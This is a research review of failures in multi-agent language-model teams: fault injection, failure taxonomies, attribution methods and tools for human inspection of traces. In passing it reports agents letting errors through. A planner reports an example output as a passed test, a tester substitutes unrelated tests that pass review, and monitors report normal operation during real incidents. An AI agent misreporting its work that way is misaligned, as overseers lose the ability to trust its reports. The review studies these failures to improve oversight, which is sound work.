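In a study of 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two alternatives to a second path for recovering from lost messages. With resending, the software submits a lost message again and discards duplicates. With evidence checking, it compares what arrived with what the task requires and fetches the information again if something is missing or inconsistent.

Resending repaired 67.9 per cent of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, and evidence checking repaired the other 32.1 per cent, with no overlap. Resending raised success from 0 to 100 per cent when messages were lost or duplicated, but did little when their content was damaged. Evidence checking raised success from 55.6 to 100 per cent for incomplete messages and from 50.0 to 100 per cent for messages that confused one item with another.

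Neither protection helps if the fault keeps recurring. In a further test, the researchers corrupted a growing share of the deliveries. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded without protection and with both protections combined.

| What the corruption reached | Sequential: without → with | Flat: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| The first handoff only | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| The handoff and all repeat deliveries | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
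| Every path for the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In the top row, a chain that could check the evidence and fetch it again did as well as the flat team, which weakens the case for choosing a topology to deal with occasional faults. The second path still helped when the fault persisted on one route. When the fault reached every route, both teams failed every time, with or without protection. Resending corrupted evidence only repeats the error, so the software has to go back to the original source.

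Final scores can also fail to show errors made during a run. In one set of faulted runs, the flat team succeeded every time without protection, yet 97.2 per cent of those runs included a step that accepted wrong evidence. Evidence checking removed the wrong acceptances without changing the success rate, which would matter to anyone who later relies on the verifier's record.

Lee and colleagues go further and replace failing agents. Their system, MA-Mesh, attaches a monitor to each agent. If an agent does not answer in time, or its output repeatedly fails a check written from another agent's point of view, a separate "meta-agent" creates a substitute with a revised role description.

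They added this to MetaGPT and had it write programs with graphical interfaces, using GPT-4.1 mini:

| Fault | MetaGPT | MetaGPT with MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stop at random | 7.4% | 66.9% |
| Damaged instructions | 21.6% | 56.9% |
| Damaged messages | 22.6% | 59.1% |

Without faults, plain MetaGPT scored 70.5 per cent, so the monitors recovered most of the loss without changing MetaGPT's pattern of collaboration. Huang and colleagues' two defences, the right to challenge and the added reviewer, did much worse in this test, scoring 47.4 per cent with damaged messages and 4.5 per cent when agents stopped. The lower score is to be expected, since a reviewer can correct a damaged message but can't do the work of an agent that has stopped.

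Lee and colleagues ran all the competing systems themselves, on benchmarks they adapted, so the size of their lead needs independent confirmation. They also assume that the monitors and the meta-agent never fail. Every message passes through a monitor, so a faulty monitor could do as much damage as a fault that reaches every path in Zhou and colleagues' test. Lee and colleagues leave that problem to the underlying computer infrastructure.

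### Message errors that nobody injected

None of these experiments measures how often messages go wrong in practice. Many network problems never reach the agents, because ordinary network software often repairs the damage. When Zhou and colleagues disrupted the network connections, for instance by delaying or dropping packets, 36 per cent of the runs showed none of the symptoms they were looking for.

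Agents also mishandle messages when the network works perfectly. Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026), in *CypherMAS*, gave each of 25 agents a coded message that only one other agent could decode. Agents could write only to their neighbours, so they had to pass the codes along and send the decoded text back. The researchers injected no faults. They tested eleven models, including the three that Zhou and colleagues used. These are the shares of agents that got their message decoded when all messages had a fixed format:

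| Model | Chain | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87% | 69% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Distance explains part of the pattern. A round trip takes about 25 steps on this chain and about four on the star. If agents mishandled 1 per cent of messages at each step, 22 per cent of requests would fail on the chain and 4 per cent on the star. Distance can't explain the results for Qwen3.5-9B, which failed even on the star. On the chain, it sent a third of its messages in the wrong direction, and nearly two thirds were repeats. All three models ignored fewer than 1 per cent of requests on the chain.

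The format mattered as well. When agents could write in ordinary sentences, Qwen3.8-27B's success on the chain rose from 55 to 96 per cent.

This limits how far Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models and topologies applies. Changing the model made little difference in their workflows, which fix who receives each message and so give a model few chances to misdirect one. In Kostromin and colleagues' test, agents chose the recipients themselves, and the same three models ranged from almost complete failure to 87 per cent on the chain. A designer who lets agents route their own messages may therefore gain more from a better model than from a different message path.

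Records of ordinary failures also suggest that information gets lost. In 851 annotated traces, *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* found that agents in one-way pipelines withheld information or ignored what they had received more often than the overall rates would predict. In centralised teams, missing or inadequate checks stood out. The traces come from several frameworks, so the topology may not be the cause, but a pipeline gives later agents few chances to recover what an earlier one left out.

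## What annotated records of failed runs show

In a fault-injection experiment, the researchers know what went wrong because they caused it. They can instead record an ordinary run and have a person or a model label the mistakes in the trace. This can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to inject, but the annotator has to infer their causes from text. A trace also can't show what the same agents would have done under another topology.

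In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The traces show clearly how testers and reviewers let errors through, but are much weaker evidence about which topology fails less.

### How the researchers derived the labels

Besides MetaGPT and ChatDev, the frameworks were HyperAgent (a planner directing specialist agents that repair software), AppWorld (a supervisor with one agent for each everyday app), AG2 (formerly AutoGen), Magentic-One and OpenManus. Six experts first read 150 traces from five of these frameworks, without a preset list of failure types. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. The experts noted what went wrong, compared their notes and grouped them into failure types until further traces produced no new ones.

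Three annotators then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three such rounds they had 14 types in three groups:

| Group | Failure type | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
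| | Steps outside its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checks wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
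| | Ends too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of labels, not runs. They also give more weight to the weakest model, because the 200 runs on CodeLlama 7B received about seven labels each, while runs of MetaGPT on GPT-4o averaged 1.6.

Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

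Agreement between the annotators averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high, but they had only 15 traces and had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements. Human agreement was 0.79 on two frameworks and two benchmarks that were not used to develop the definitions, and this figure is probably the better guide to how clear the definitions are.

OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. With worked examples in its prompt, it matched the experts' labels 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Without the examples, kappa was 0.58. Most failure types are absent from most traces, which makes a high rate of agreement easier to reach. The published error rates imply that the experts applied about 16 per cent of the possible labels, so a program that never reported a failure would have matched the experts about 84 per cent of the time. Judged against the experts' labels,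 o1 missed 23 per cent of the failures, and 17 per cent of the failures it reported were wrong.

### MetaGPT and ChatDev on the same tasks

ChatDev and MetaGPT both used GPT-4o to attempt the same 30 programs, including chess, Sudoku and noughts and crosses. Cemri and colleagues chose fairly easy tasks, many with solutions available online. People checked the results and found that ChatDev failed on 20 tasks (66.7 per cent) and MetaGPT on 18 (60 per cent). These counts rely on group sizes inferred from the published percentages. The difference of two programs is too small to rank the frameworks.

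The researchers then extended the set to 100 tasks and used o1 to label the runs. With GPT-4o, ChatDev received 118 labels for system design and 116 for misalignment, compared with 38 and 47 for MetaGPT. Most of the gap in system design comes from runs that o1 labelled as disobeying the task's requirements, 89 for ChatDev and 13 for MetaGPT. MetaGPT received more labels for verification, with 77 to ChatDev's 30.

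Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's standard operating procedures keep its agents to the specification, while ChatDev's separate review and testing phases catch more errors. Their counts for the two kinds of faulty checking, in runs per hundred, add some detail:

| Backbone model | ChatDev: missing or incomplete | ChatDev: wrong | MetaGPT: missing or incomplete | MetaGPT: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
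| GPT-4o | 10 | 19 | 57 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 52 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 16 | 12 | 51 | 32 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 67 | 69 | 55 | 56 |

MetaGPT's rate of missing or incomplete checks stays between 51 and 57 per cent across models, as one would expect if the framework's procedure were responsible. ChatDev's rate rises from 10 to 67 per cent as the model gets weaker, which suggests that its review phases depend on a reviewer competent enough to use them.

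Cemri and colleagues may not have run MetaGPT's full simulated company, however. They describe MetaGPT as having agents "such as a Coder and a Verifier", and in the trace they print, an agent named SimpleCoder writes the program. If they ran fewer than the five roles in the original MetaGPT paper, the missing roles could explain the missing checks.

Switching to a weaker model also affected the number of failures more than switching frameworks did. Replacing GPT-4o with CodeLlama raised the total from 264 failure labels to 801 for ChatDev and from 162 to 580 for MetaGPT. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove these failures. That could still be true, but in their data weaker models produced many more of them.

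### Why errors got past the testers

In the MetaGPT trace that Cemri and colleagues print, the task is to write a chess game. The coder's first draft defines the pieces and gives rules for the pawn, but has only the comment "Add more piece logic here" in place of rules for the other pieces.

The tests then place a knight, a bishop, a rook, a queen and a king on the board in turn and check that each can make one move, such as the knight from b1 to c3. Each piece is allowed to move that way, and none of the printed tests includes a forbidden move, so a program that let every piece move anywhere would pass all five.

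Even the pawn rules contain a mistake. In the tests, White's pieces start on row 0, so White's pawns belong on row 1, but the code allows White's opening double step only from row 6. A white pawn that reached row 6 would make the program look up row 8, but the board only has rows 0 to 7. Cemri and colleagues label the run as wrong verification because it has a tester's output but no test of the rules.

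ChatDev had a similar failure with the same game, chess. Its program compiled and passed the review phases, but it had runtime bugs because no agent had checked it against the rules. Cemri and colleagues found that many reviewing agents checked only whether the code compiled or still contained "to do" comments, even when their prompts asked for a thorough review.

In other traces, the information needed to catch the mistake had already reached the agent that needed it. One agent in a peer-review system calculated that a painter needed 14 more hours to finish his rooms, then received another agent's correct answer of 49. It checked that solution, agreed with it, and rated its confidence in this feedback 10 out of 10, but kept 14 as its own final answer. In a HyperAgent run, the executor said its output was only an example, but the planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test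 as passed.

Extra message paths help an agent that would otherwise lack information, as in the experiments with lost messages, but the agents in these two cases had the information and failed to use it. An ordinary software check, such as one that prevents a test from being marked as passed without a record that it ran, would have stopped the HyperAgent error under any topology.

### Two attempts to repair ChatDev

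Cemri and colleagues also ran an experiment to try to fix some of the failures they had labelled. They first rewrote ChatDev's role instructions, telling the tester to look for edge cases and giving the chief executive agent authority to make final decisions and end conversations. In the second attempt, they changed the topology from a one-way process to a loop that ends when the chief technology officer agent confirms that the reviews have been satisfied or when the team reaches an iteration limit.

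They made comparable changes to AG2 and tested it on school mathematics problems. One version had new instructions for checking the answer, and the other used three specialised agents (a problem solver, a coder and a verifier). The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Version | ChatDev: 32 programs | ChatDev: HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0 | 89.6 | 84.75 ± 1.94 | 84.25 ± 1.86 |
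| New prompts | 34.4 | 90.3 | 89.75 ± 1.44 | 89.00 ± 1.38 |
| New topology | 40.6 | 91.5 | 85.50 ± 1.18 | 88.83 ± 1.51 |

For ChatDev, the new topology looks better than the new prompts, but the scores have no reported margin of error and the counts are small. Of the 32 programs, the original version completed 8, the version with new prompts 11, and the version with the new topology 13. Even if the new topology kept all eight original successes and added five, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06. The best case for the new prompts is p = 0.25. On HumanEval, the new prompts gained about one problem out of 164 and the new topology about three.

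The comparison also does not separate prompts from topology cleanly. Cemri and colleagues list giving the chief executive the final decision as a prompt change, although it changes who has authority. They attribute the larger gain to a new topology in the appendix, but to an added check against the task's overall objective in the main text. The loop may also have used more model calls. Rerunning the original chain to match the loop's number of calls, and keeping the better program, would show how much of the gain came from the return path.

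On AG2, the prompts did at least as well as the new topology. With GPT-4, they added 5 points, while the new topology's three specialised agents added less than one. Cemri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that topology changes were more effective for both systems, because o1 found fewer failures in the traces from the changed topologies. Fewer labelled failures evidently don't guarantee a matching rise in correct answers.

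The repairs suggest that some of ChatDev's failures come from its organisation, since the model stayed the same. But the repairs are modest, and the best version still failed on 19 of the 32 programs. Cemri and colleagues say that more comprehensive changes are needed.

### Labels in runs that succeeded

A label is useful for diagnosis if it appears more often in failed runs than in successful ones. The difference was small for ChatDev's 30 programs. Successful runs can also have verification errors, because a poor check does no visible harm when the program is already right. The annotator found wrong verification in 2 of the 10 successful runs and 5 of the 20 failed ones, and missing or incomplete verification in 1 of the 10 and 2 of the 20.

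Cemri and colleagues describe two other types of failure, not recognising when to stop and withholding information, as critical because they appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. The first appeared in two ChatDev runs and the second in one. Since two thirds of the runs failed, there was a 44 per cent chance that both runs with the first type would be failures by coincidence.

The corresponding figures for MetaGPT look like an error. Converted from percentages to runs, the totals for MetaGPT and ChatDev are identical for all 14 failure types. For example, each framework has seven runs with wrong verification, six with repeated steps, and four with actions that contradict the reasoning. Only the division between successful and failed runs differs. Such an exact match is very unlikely, and the simplest explanation is that the same set of labels was paired with both frameworks' outcomes.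 The two frameworks' figures therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

### Symptoms, causes and topology

Most of the labels describe what an agent did, but the names of the three groups imply a cause. For example, disobeying the task's requirements counts as a system design failure. ChatDev was asked to write a Wordle game without a fixed word list, but the game it wrote used one. Cemri and colleagues attribute this to how the framework interprets specifications, but a single model that ignored the instruction would have produced the same program. They acknowledge that the model's limits can also cause such failures.

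One mistake can also fit several labels. In an AppWorld run, the supervisor repeatedly tried to log in to a phone app with an email address. The phone agent had access to documentation showing that the username was the phone number, but did not tell the supervisor. The published label is withheld information, but the supervisor also failed to ask for the correct username. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such cases often have no single correct diagnosis, and its benchmark keeps several experts' judgements for each run.

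Sometimes the cause is simpler than the labels suggest. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse's error logs with Qwen-2.5-14B as the backbone. On two of three benchmarks, 53 and 57 per cent of the failures happened because a model broke a required output format, often while recruiting the experts, and the team never produced a final answer. A more lenient parser might fix that without any change to the team.

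Topologies are also hard to compare because most of the frameworks ran on different benchmarks. Cemri and colleagues suggest that AppWorld's star topology may be why it often stopped too early, but no other framework attempted the same tasks. The benchmark alone can change a framework's failure profile considerably. AG2 averaged 0.53 system design failures per run on school mathematics and 1.19 on olympiad problems. Cemri and colleagues warn against reading their profiles of the seven frameworks as a ranking, though they also cite them as a sign that explicit verifiers help.

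All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the frequencies are probably outdated. The traces are still useful as examples of how a check can fail.

### Later uses of the labels

*MAADBench* (2026) applies the 14 failure types to runs on five backbone models without anyone reading the traces. A fixed rule converts the error code of each failed action into a label, which removes the annotator's judgement but requires a test system that produces such codes. The benchmark also adds two groups to the original list, one for failures of a single agent, such as faulty arithmetic or following a distractor, and one for errors that an agent inherits from an earlier failure. Counting inherited errors separately matters for topology because one early mistake in a long chain can otherwise look like several independent ones.

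*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives a new list of failure types for each system from its traces, with no human annotation. The method accepts a list only if independent annotators apply it consistently to traces they have not seen. The paper compares these lists with the original 14 types, which it finds to be a strong baseline. Tailored lists may help a developer more, but systems with different lists are harder to compare. For research on topology, a common list with a rule for inherited errors seems more useful.

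*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* describes another successor, AgentFail, which sorts failures by whether the root cause lies in the agent, the workflow or the underlying platform. This is closer to what a comparison of topologies needs, since rearranging the agents would remove only some of these causes. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* notes that existing diagnostic methods mostly work from the trace and do not explicitly account for the communication topology.

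Benchmark traces also leave out failures that nobody notices during the run. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied incidents in a deployed agent system. During these incidents, every automatic monitor reported normal operation, and people discovered the problem hours to months later. The failures in Cemri and colleagues' collection mostly end in an unfinished task or a wrong answer, which an evaluator can recognise after the run.

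## How easily people can inspect a team's work

Cemri and colleagues' experts each spent more than 20 hours reading traces of failed runs. Few people responsible for a team's work can spend that long, so a topology that made faults easier to find would have an advantage. However, no published study appears to have compared how accurately or quickly people find faults in traces from different topologies. Qi and colleagues note that a team's structure affects which failures anyone can observe and attribute, and that earlier surveys have hardly explored the connection. The available evidence is indirect and comes from people who annotated failed runs, software that tries to find faults, and small user studies of debugging tools.

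Researchers could measure four parts of inspection separately. The first is how many messages or words a person has to read. The second is whether the record states intermediate results, such as a list of requirements or each agent's first answer, or leaves the reader to reconstruct them. The third is how accurately and quickly people can identify the agent and step responsible for a mistake, and the fourth is whether correcting that step rescues the run. A topology can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a one-page summary is quick to read but little help in locating a mistake that it omits.

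### Finding the decisive mistake by hand

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed runs on questions that require tools such as a web browser. For 126 of the logs, a program assembled a separate team for each question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, in which a coordinating agent directs four specialists, and have 5 to 130 steps.

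They define a decisive error as an action whose correction would turn the failed run into a success. If there are several, the earliest counts:

(i\*, t\*) = the earliest pair (i, t) for which correcting agent i's action at step t makes the run succeed.

Suppose a web agent copies a number from the wrong page at step 6, and the coordinating agent reports it as the final answer at step 9. The web agent is responsible for the error if a correct number at step 6 would have led to the right answer.

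Three experts divided up the logs. For each log, an expert named one agent, one step and a reason, and marked any labels they were unsure of. The experts then discussed the uncertain labels until they all agreed. Finally, each checked another expert's labels to make sure they had applied the same standard. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. The annotators had to visit websites themselves to decide whether a web agent had missed information or the information wasn't there.

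The experts were uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and still disagreed about some of them when they voted. Several agents often made mistakes in the same run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the experts then had to pick the most severe mistake, which is not necessarily the earliest decisive one. The experts relied on reading and discussion and did not rerun the team with the mistake corrected. The final labels are their consensus, so the study doesn't show how often one person working alone would be right.

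### Automated attribution

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also tested three ways for GPT-4o to find the agent and the step responsible for a mistake. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The table gives its accuracy in per cent when it was not given the correct answer to the team's question. People checking a team's work usually don't have that answer either.

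| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the generated teams, every method was worse than random guessing at finding the step. Giving the step-by-step method the correct answer raised its accuracy from 15.3 to 25.5 per cent.

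Reading the whole log identified the agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the step 8.7 per cent, while reading step by step identified the agent 32.1 per cent of the time and the step 14.2 per cent. These figures are averaged over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer. The paper's abstract presents 53.5 and 14.2 per cent as the results of a single best method, although they come from different methods.

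Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than naming the step, partly because one agent may act many times. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a prediction can name the wrong step and still name the right agent. Knowing the agent may be enough to decide whose instructions to improve. Across all the Magentic-One logs combined, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. Knowing the agent is much less useful to someone who needs to know why a particular answer is wrong.

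Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and all three methods almost never identified the right step in logs of 93 to 130 steps. When predictions within five steps of the right one were counted as correct, the whole-log method's accuracy rose to 43.1 per cent on Magentic-One. A reader would then have up to 11 steps to check, which saves a lot of work in a log of 100 steps but almost none in a log of 12.

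Newer methods do better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal activations as the model reads the log, rather than asking the model for a verdict. A second, smaller network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, then scores each step. *ReCast* was the most accurate of the methods it compared on all four benchmarks. On Who&When, it beat the strongest competitor at finding the labelled step by 5.65 percentage points (roughly seven logs) for the generated teams and 9.19 points (roughly five logs) for Magentic-One. The network scores each step but gives no reason, so a person would still have to work out what went wrong.

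Some of the apparent difficulty may come from accepting only one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* scores models on how well they rank the steps that several experts had named. Models did well on this measure when the researchers sampled several varied answers from each. The paper concludes that the near-random results on Who&When are due more to the test than to the models. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since a model can rank several plausible steps highly and still miss the one that mattered most.

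*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* tests whether knowing the topology helps with diagnosing types of failure, though not with finding the agent or step responsible. For each of the 851 annotated traces, the researchers gave a small model the topology that produced it, how often each failure type occurs under that topology and what those failures tend to look like. The model's average F1 over the 14 failure types rose from 0.173 to 0.350. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, improved only from 0.372 to 0.399. Part of the gain could come from the failure rates, which would help even a model that made no use of the structure. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same information helps human inspectors, though it would be easy to give it to them.

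### Who is responsible depends on the method

A different approach is to change one agent and measure the effect on the team's average score. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Kim and colleagues' four team topologies: independent, decentralised, centralised and hybrid. It compared removing the agent, asking a language model to imagine its removal, giving the agent a different backbone model, and improving its prompt.

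To see how concentrated the effects were, they used normalised entropy,

H = −(sum of pᵢ × log pᵢ) ÷ log n,

where n is the number of agents and pᵢ is agent i's share of the total effect, ignoring whether the effect is good or bad. H is 0 if one agent accounts for everything and 1 if all agents matter equally. These are the results on PlanCraft, the Minecraft crafting benchmark:

| Change | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
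|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Imagine its removal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Replace its model | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Improve its prompt | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Measuring responsibility by removing agents makes it look more concentrated in centralised teams than in decentralised ones, while measuring it by replacing their models gives the opposite result. In centralised teams, this is because removal assigns more responsibility to agents the team can't run without, especially the coordinating agent, even though that agent may make very few mistakes. Replacing its model keeps the role in place, so it measures only how much the quality of the agent's work matters.

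When the researchers chose one agent's prompt to improve based on the effect of improved prompts, average success was 48 to 49 per cent, compared with 44.2 per cent when they based the choice on the effect of removing agents.

A model's predictions of how a team would perform with agents removed were a poor substitute for actually removing them. On PlanCraft, the model was wrong in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, mostly because it expected the reduced team to succeed when it failed. For hybrid teams, the predicted and actual rankings of reduced teams were nearly unrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.14. For centralised teams, the correlations were 0.67 to 0.80, probably because it is easy to guess that a team without its coordinating agent will do badly. Even for centralised teams, guessing the average score every time would have been more accurate than using the model's predicted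 scores. A person reading a trace faces the same problem as the model, because the trace doesn't show what would have happened without an agent.

The way of averaging the effects matters less, except when agents duplicate each other. Suppose a team solves 60 per cent of its tasks if it has at least one of two identical agents and none if it has neither. Leave-one-out, the simplest method, gives each agent a contribution of zero because removing either one from the full team changes nothing. The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over every order in which agents could join. Whichever of the two joins first adds 60 percentage points and the other adds none, so each averages 30. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the two methods' rankings had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the kind of change. On an office benchmark where two agents had the same role, the correlations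 were only 0.10 to 0.50.

The ranking of agents also depends on the goal. In a medical team, it nearly reversed when the researchers scored ethical reasoning instead of diagnostic accuracy. These methods all measure average effects over many tasks, so they can help a designer decide which agent to change, but they can't identify the mistake in a particular run or help a reader decide whether to trust its report.

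### Tools for human readers

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built AGDebugger, which lets a person step through a team's messages, return to an earlier point, edit a message and run the team again from there. They tested it on two failed Magentic-One runs. In one, the team had to find how many at-bats a baseball player had in 1977, and in the other, which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. One log had 71 messages and 6,368 words, and the other had 90 messages and 7,230 words.

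Six participants each diagnosed two runs, one with AGDebugger and the other with a reduced version that had no resets or overview. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about ten minutes reading before their first edit. Reading even the shorter log in full would take 25 minutes at 250 words a minute, so they must have skimmed. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but the participants described the errors equally well with both versions.

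Their answers also show why it is difficult to blame a failure on one agent. In the baseball run, participants found that the web agent had misread a table of statistics, that the coordinating agent's instructions had left out sorting the table, and that the team had fallen back on naming a famous player.

Eight other participants received a list of these errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the teams to the right answer. All eight edited at least one message, but only two succeeded. Both had edited early messages. One switched the team from web search to code, and the other simplified an instruction. Knowing what had gone wrong was often not enough to fix it. For example, participants sometimes gave the web agent several tasks at once, although it could carry out only one per instruction. Random variation in the models' output also made it hard to tell whether an edit had worked.

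AGDebugger can work with any team that communicates by messages, but the study covers only a team with a coordinating agent. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works only with such teams and compares several runs of the same task. The tool looks for points where the subject of the coordinating agent's messages changes abruptly, and has a language model describe the result reached at each stage, such as "found the exchange rate". The developer corrects this list of milestones, and the tool shows which runs reached each one. From there the developer can open the agents' actions and then the raw logs.

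Five developers who had not helped to design InconLens tried it in sessions of about 70 minutes, including introductions, questionnaires and an interview. They completed five guided tasks, from comparing the outcomes of several Magentic-One runs to checking a suspected cause in the logs. They rated the mental demand at 2.8 and their frustration at 2.2 on a seven-point scale, and one said that comparing such logs by hand used to take hours. The opinions are encouraging, but Yan and colleagues did not compare the tool with an ordinary log viewer or report how many faults the participants found.

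A better interface can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors in an agent system's long record, and sometimes trusted a result because the process looked reasonable. With a new interface designed for the study, users found errors faster and felt more confident than without it, but their judgements of whether the work was correct did not meaningfully improve. A study of topologies would therefore have to measure accuracy as well as time and satisfaction, since a tidy record might well raise confidence without improving accuracy.

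### SOP documents as checkpoints

A team that follows a standard operating procedure (SOP) produces a requirements list, a design and a set of tests, so a reader can check these one at a time instead of following a whole conversation. Developers seem to want this. When Yan and colleagues interviewed developers while designing InconLens, one asked for checkpoints that split a task into stages, each with an expected result, and a later participant valued the tool's milestones for the same reason. But those milestones came from a language model and the developer, not from documents the agents had written for each other. No test appears to have compared readers given SOP documents with readers given only a conversation log.

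The documents can also make unfinished work look finished. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* describes a team that used a shared message pool to build a command-line file-transfer program. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares a number, and these passed the next review. Someone who checked only that the tests existed and had passed review would find nothing wrong.

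The reader has to compare the tests with the reviewer's request to catch this. Explicit documents make that comparison possible, and a list that links each requirement to its test would make it quicker. But if the gap is in the requirements document, the reader has to check the user's original request.

### Summaries from a coordinating agent

A coordinating agent's messages are a natural place to start reading. Yan and colleagues build InconLens's milestones from these messages because the workers' records contain a lot of low-level detail. This very likely shortens the reading, but they don't report by how much, or how many errors a reader would miss by reading no further.

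An automatic summary of errors can miss their cause. In one case study, an expert examined five failed Magentic-One runs that were meant to rebalance an investment portfolio. The summary showed that the web agent had repeated the same searches without making progress, but only the raw logs showed that it was stuck because the websites had blocked it with a CAPTCHA. A developer who read only the summary might have rewritten the search instructions, which would not have got past the block.

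A coordinating agent can also report a worker's error as a success. In the HyperAgent run from Cemri and colleagues' collection, for instance, the planner mistook an example output for a passed test, so it would have reported a pass even in an honest summary.

This matters more because the agent most often responsible for the failure in Who&When's Magentic-One logs was the web-browsing worker, not the coordinating agent. The summary condenses the part of the record where most of those failures began. Linking each claim in a summary to the worker's message or tool output would let a reader check the important claims without reading the whole record. InconLens keeps the raw logs available for such checks, and its expert needed them to find the cause.

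### Disagreement in debate transcripts

Kim and colleagues describe debate exchanges as a form of verification through explicit challenge and response. Conflicting first answers are a useful sign to a human reader that a question needs a closer look, but they don't show which agent is right. Agents that share a backbone model may also all start with the same mistake and never disagree.

A reader who sees only a team's final agreement can't tell whether the debate corrected errors or introduced them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that after agents read each other's responses, errors of reasoning and evidence became less common, but errors in reaching consensus became more common. Later rounds also had more failures to recover from an earlier mistake.

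Agents can give up a correct answer even when they have enough evidence for it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) kept the receiving agent's evidence the same and changed only the message from the agent before it. With the message present, up to 32 per cent of the receiver's correct answers became wrong. In 94 per cent of audited cases, the receiver moved towards the sender's particular wrong answer. These agents worked in a pipeline, so the rate may differ in a debate, but debating agents also read each other's messages before they revise.

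If two of three agents start with the right answer and the third persuades both to change, the final vote is unanimous for the wrong answer and looks more reliable than the original two-to-one split. An agent can also say it agrees without changing its answer, as one did in the painter problem in Cemri and colleagues' collection.

A debate among three agents over three rounds produces nine answers with their reasons, which may be more text than one agent's solution. A reader can save time by comparing each agent's first and last answers, then reading the messages just before any change. This works only if the framework stores the answers that agents give before seeing each other's work. If it keeps only the final answers or a judge's verdict, the reader can't see the disagreement that the debate was supposed to expose.
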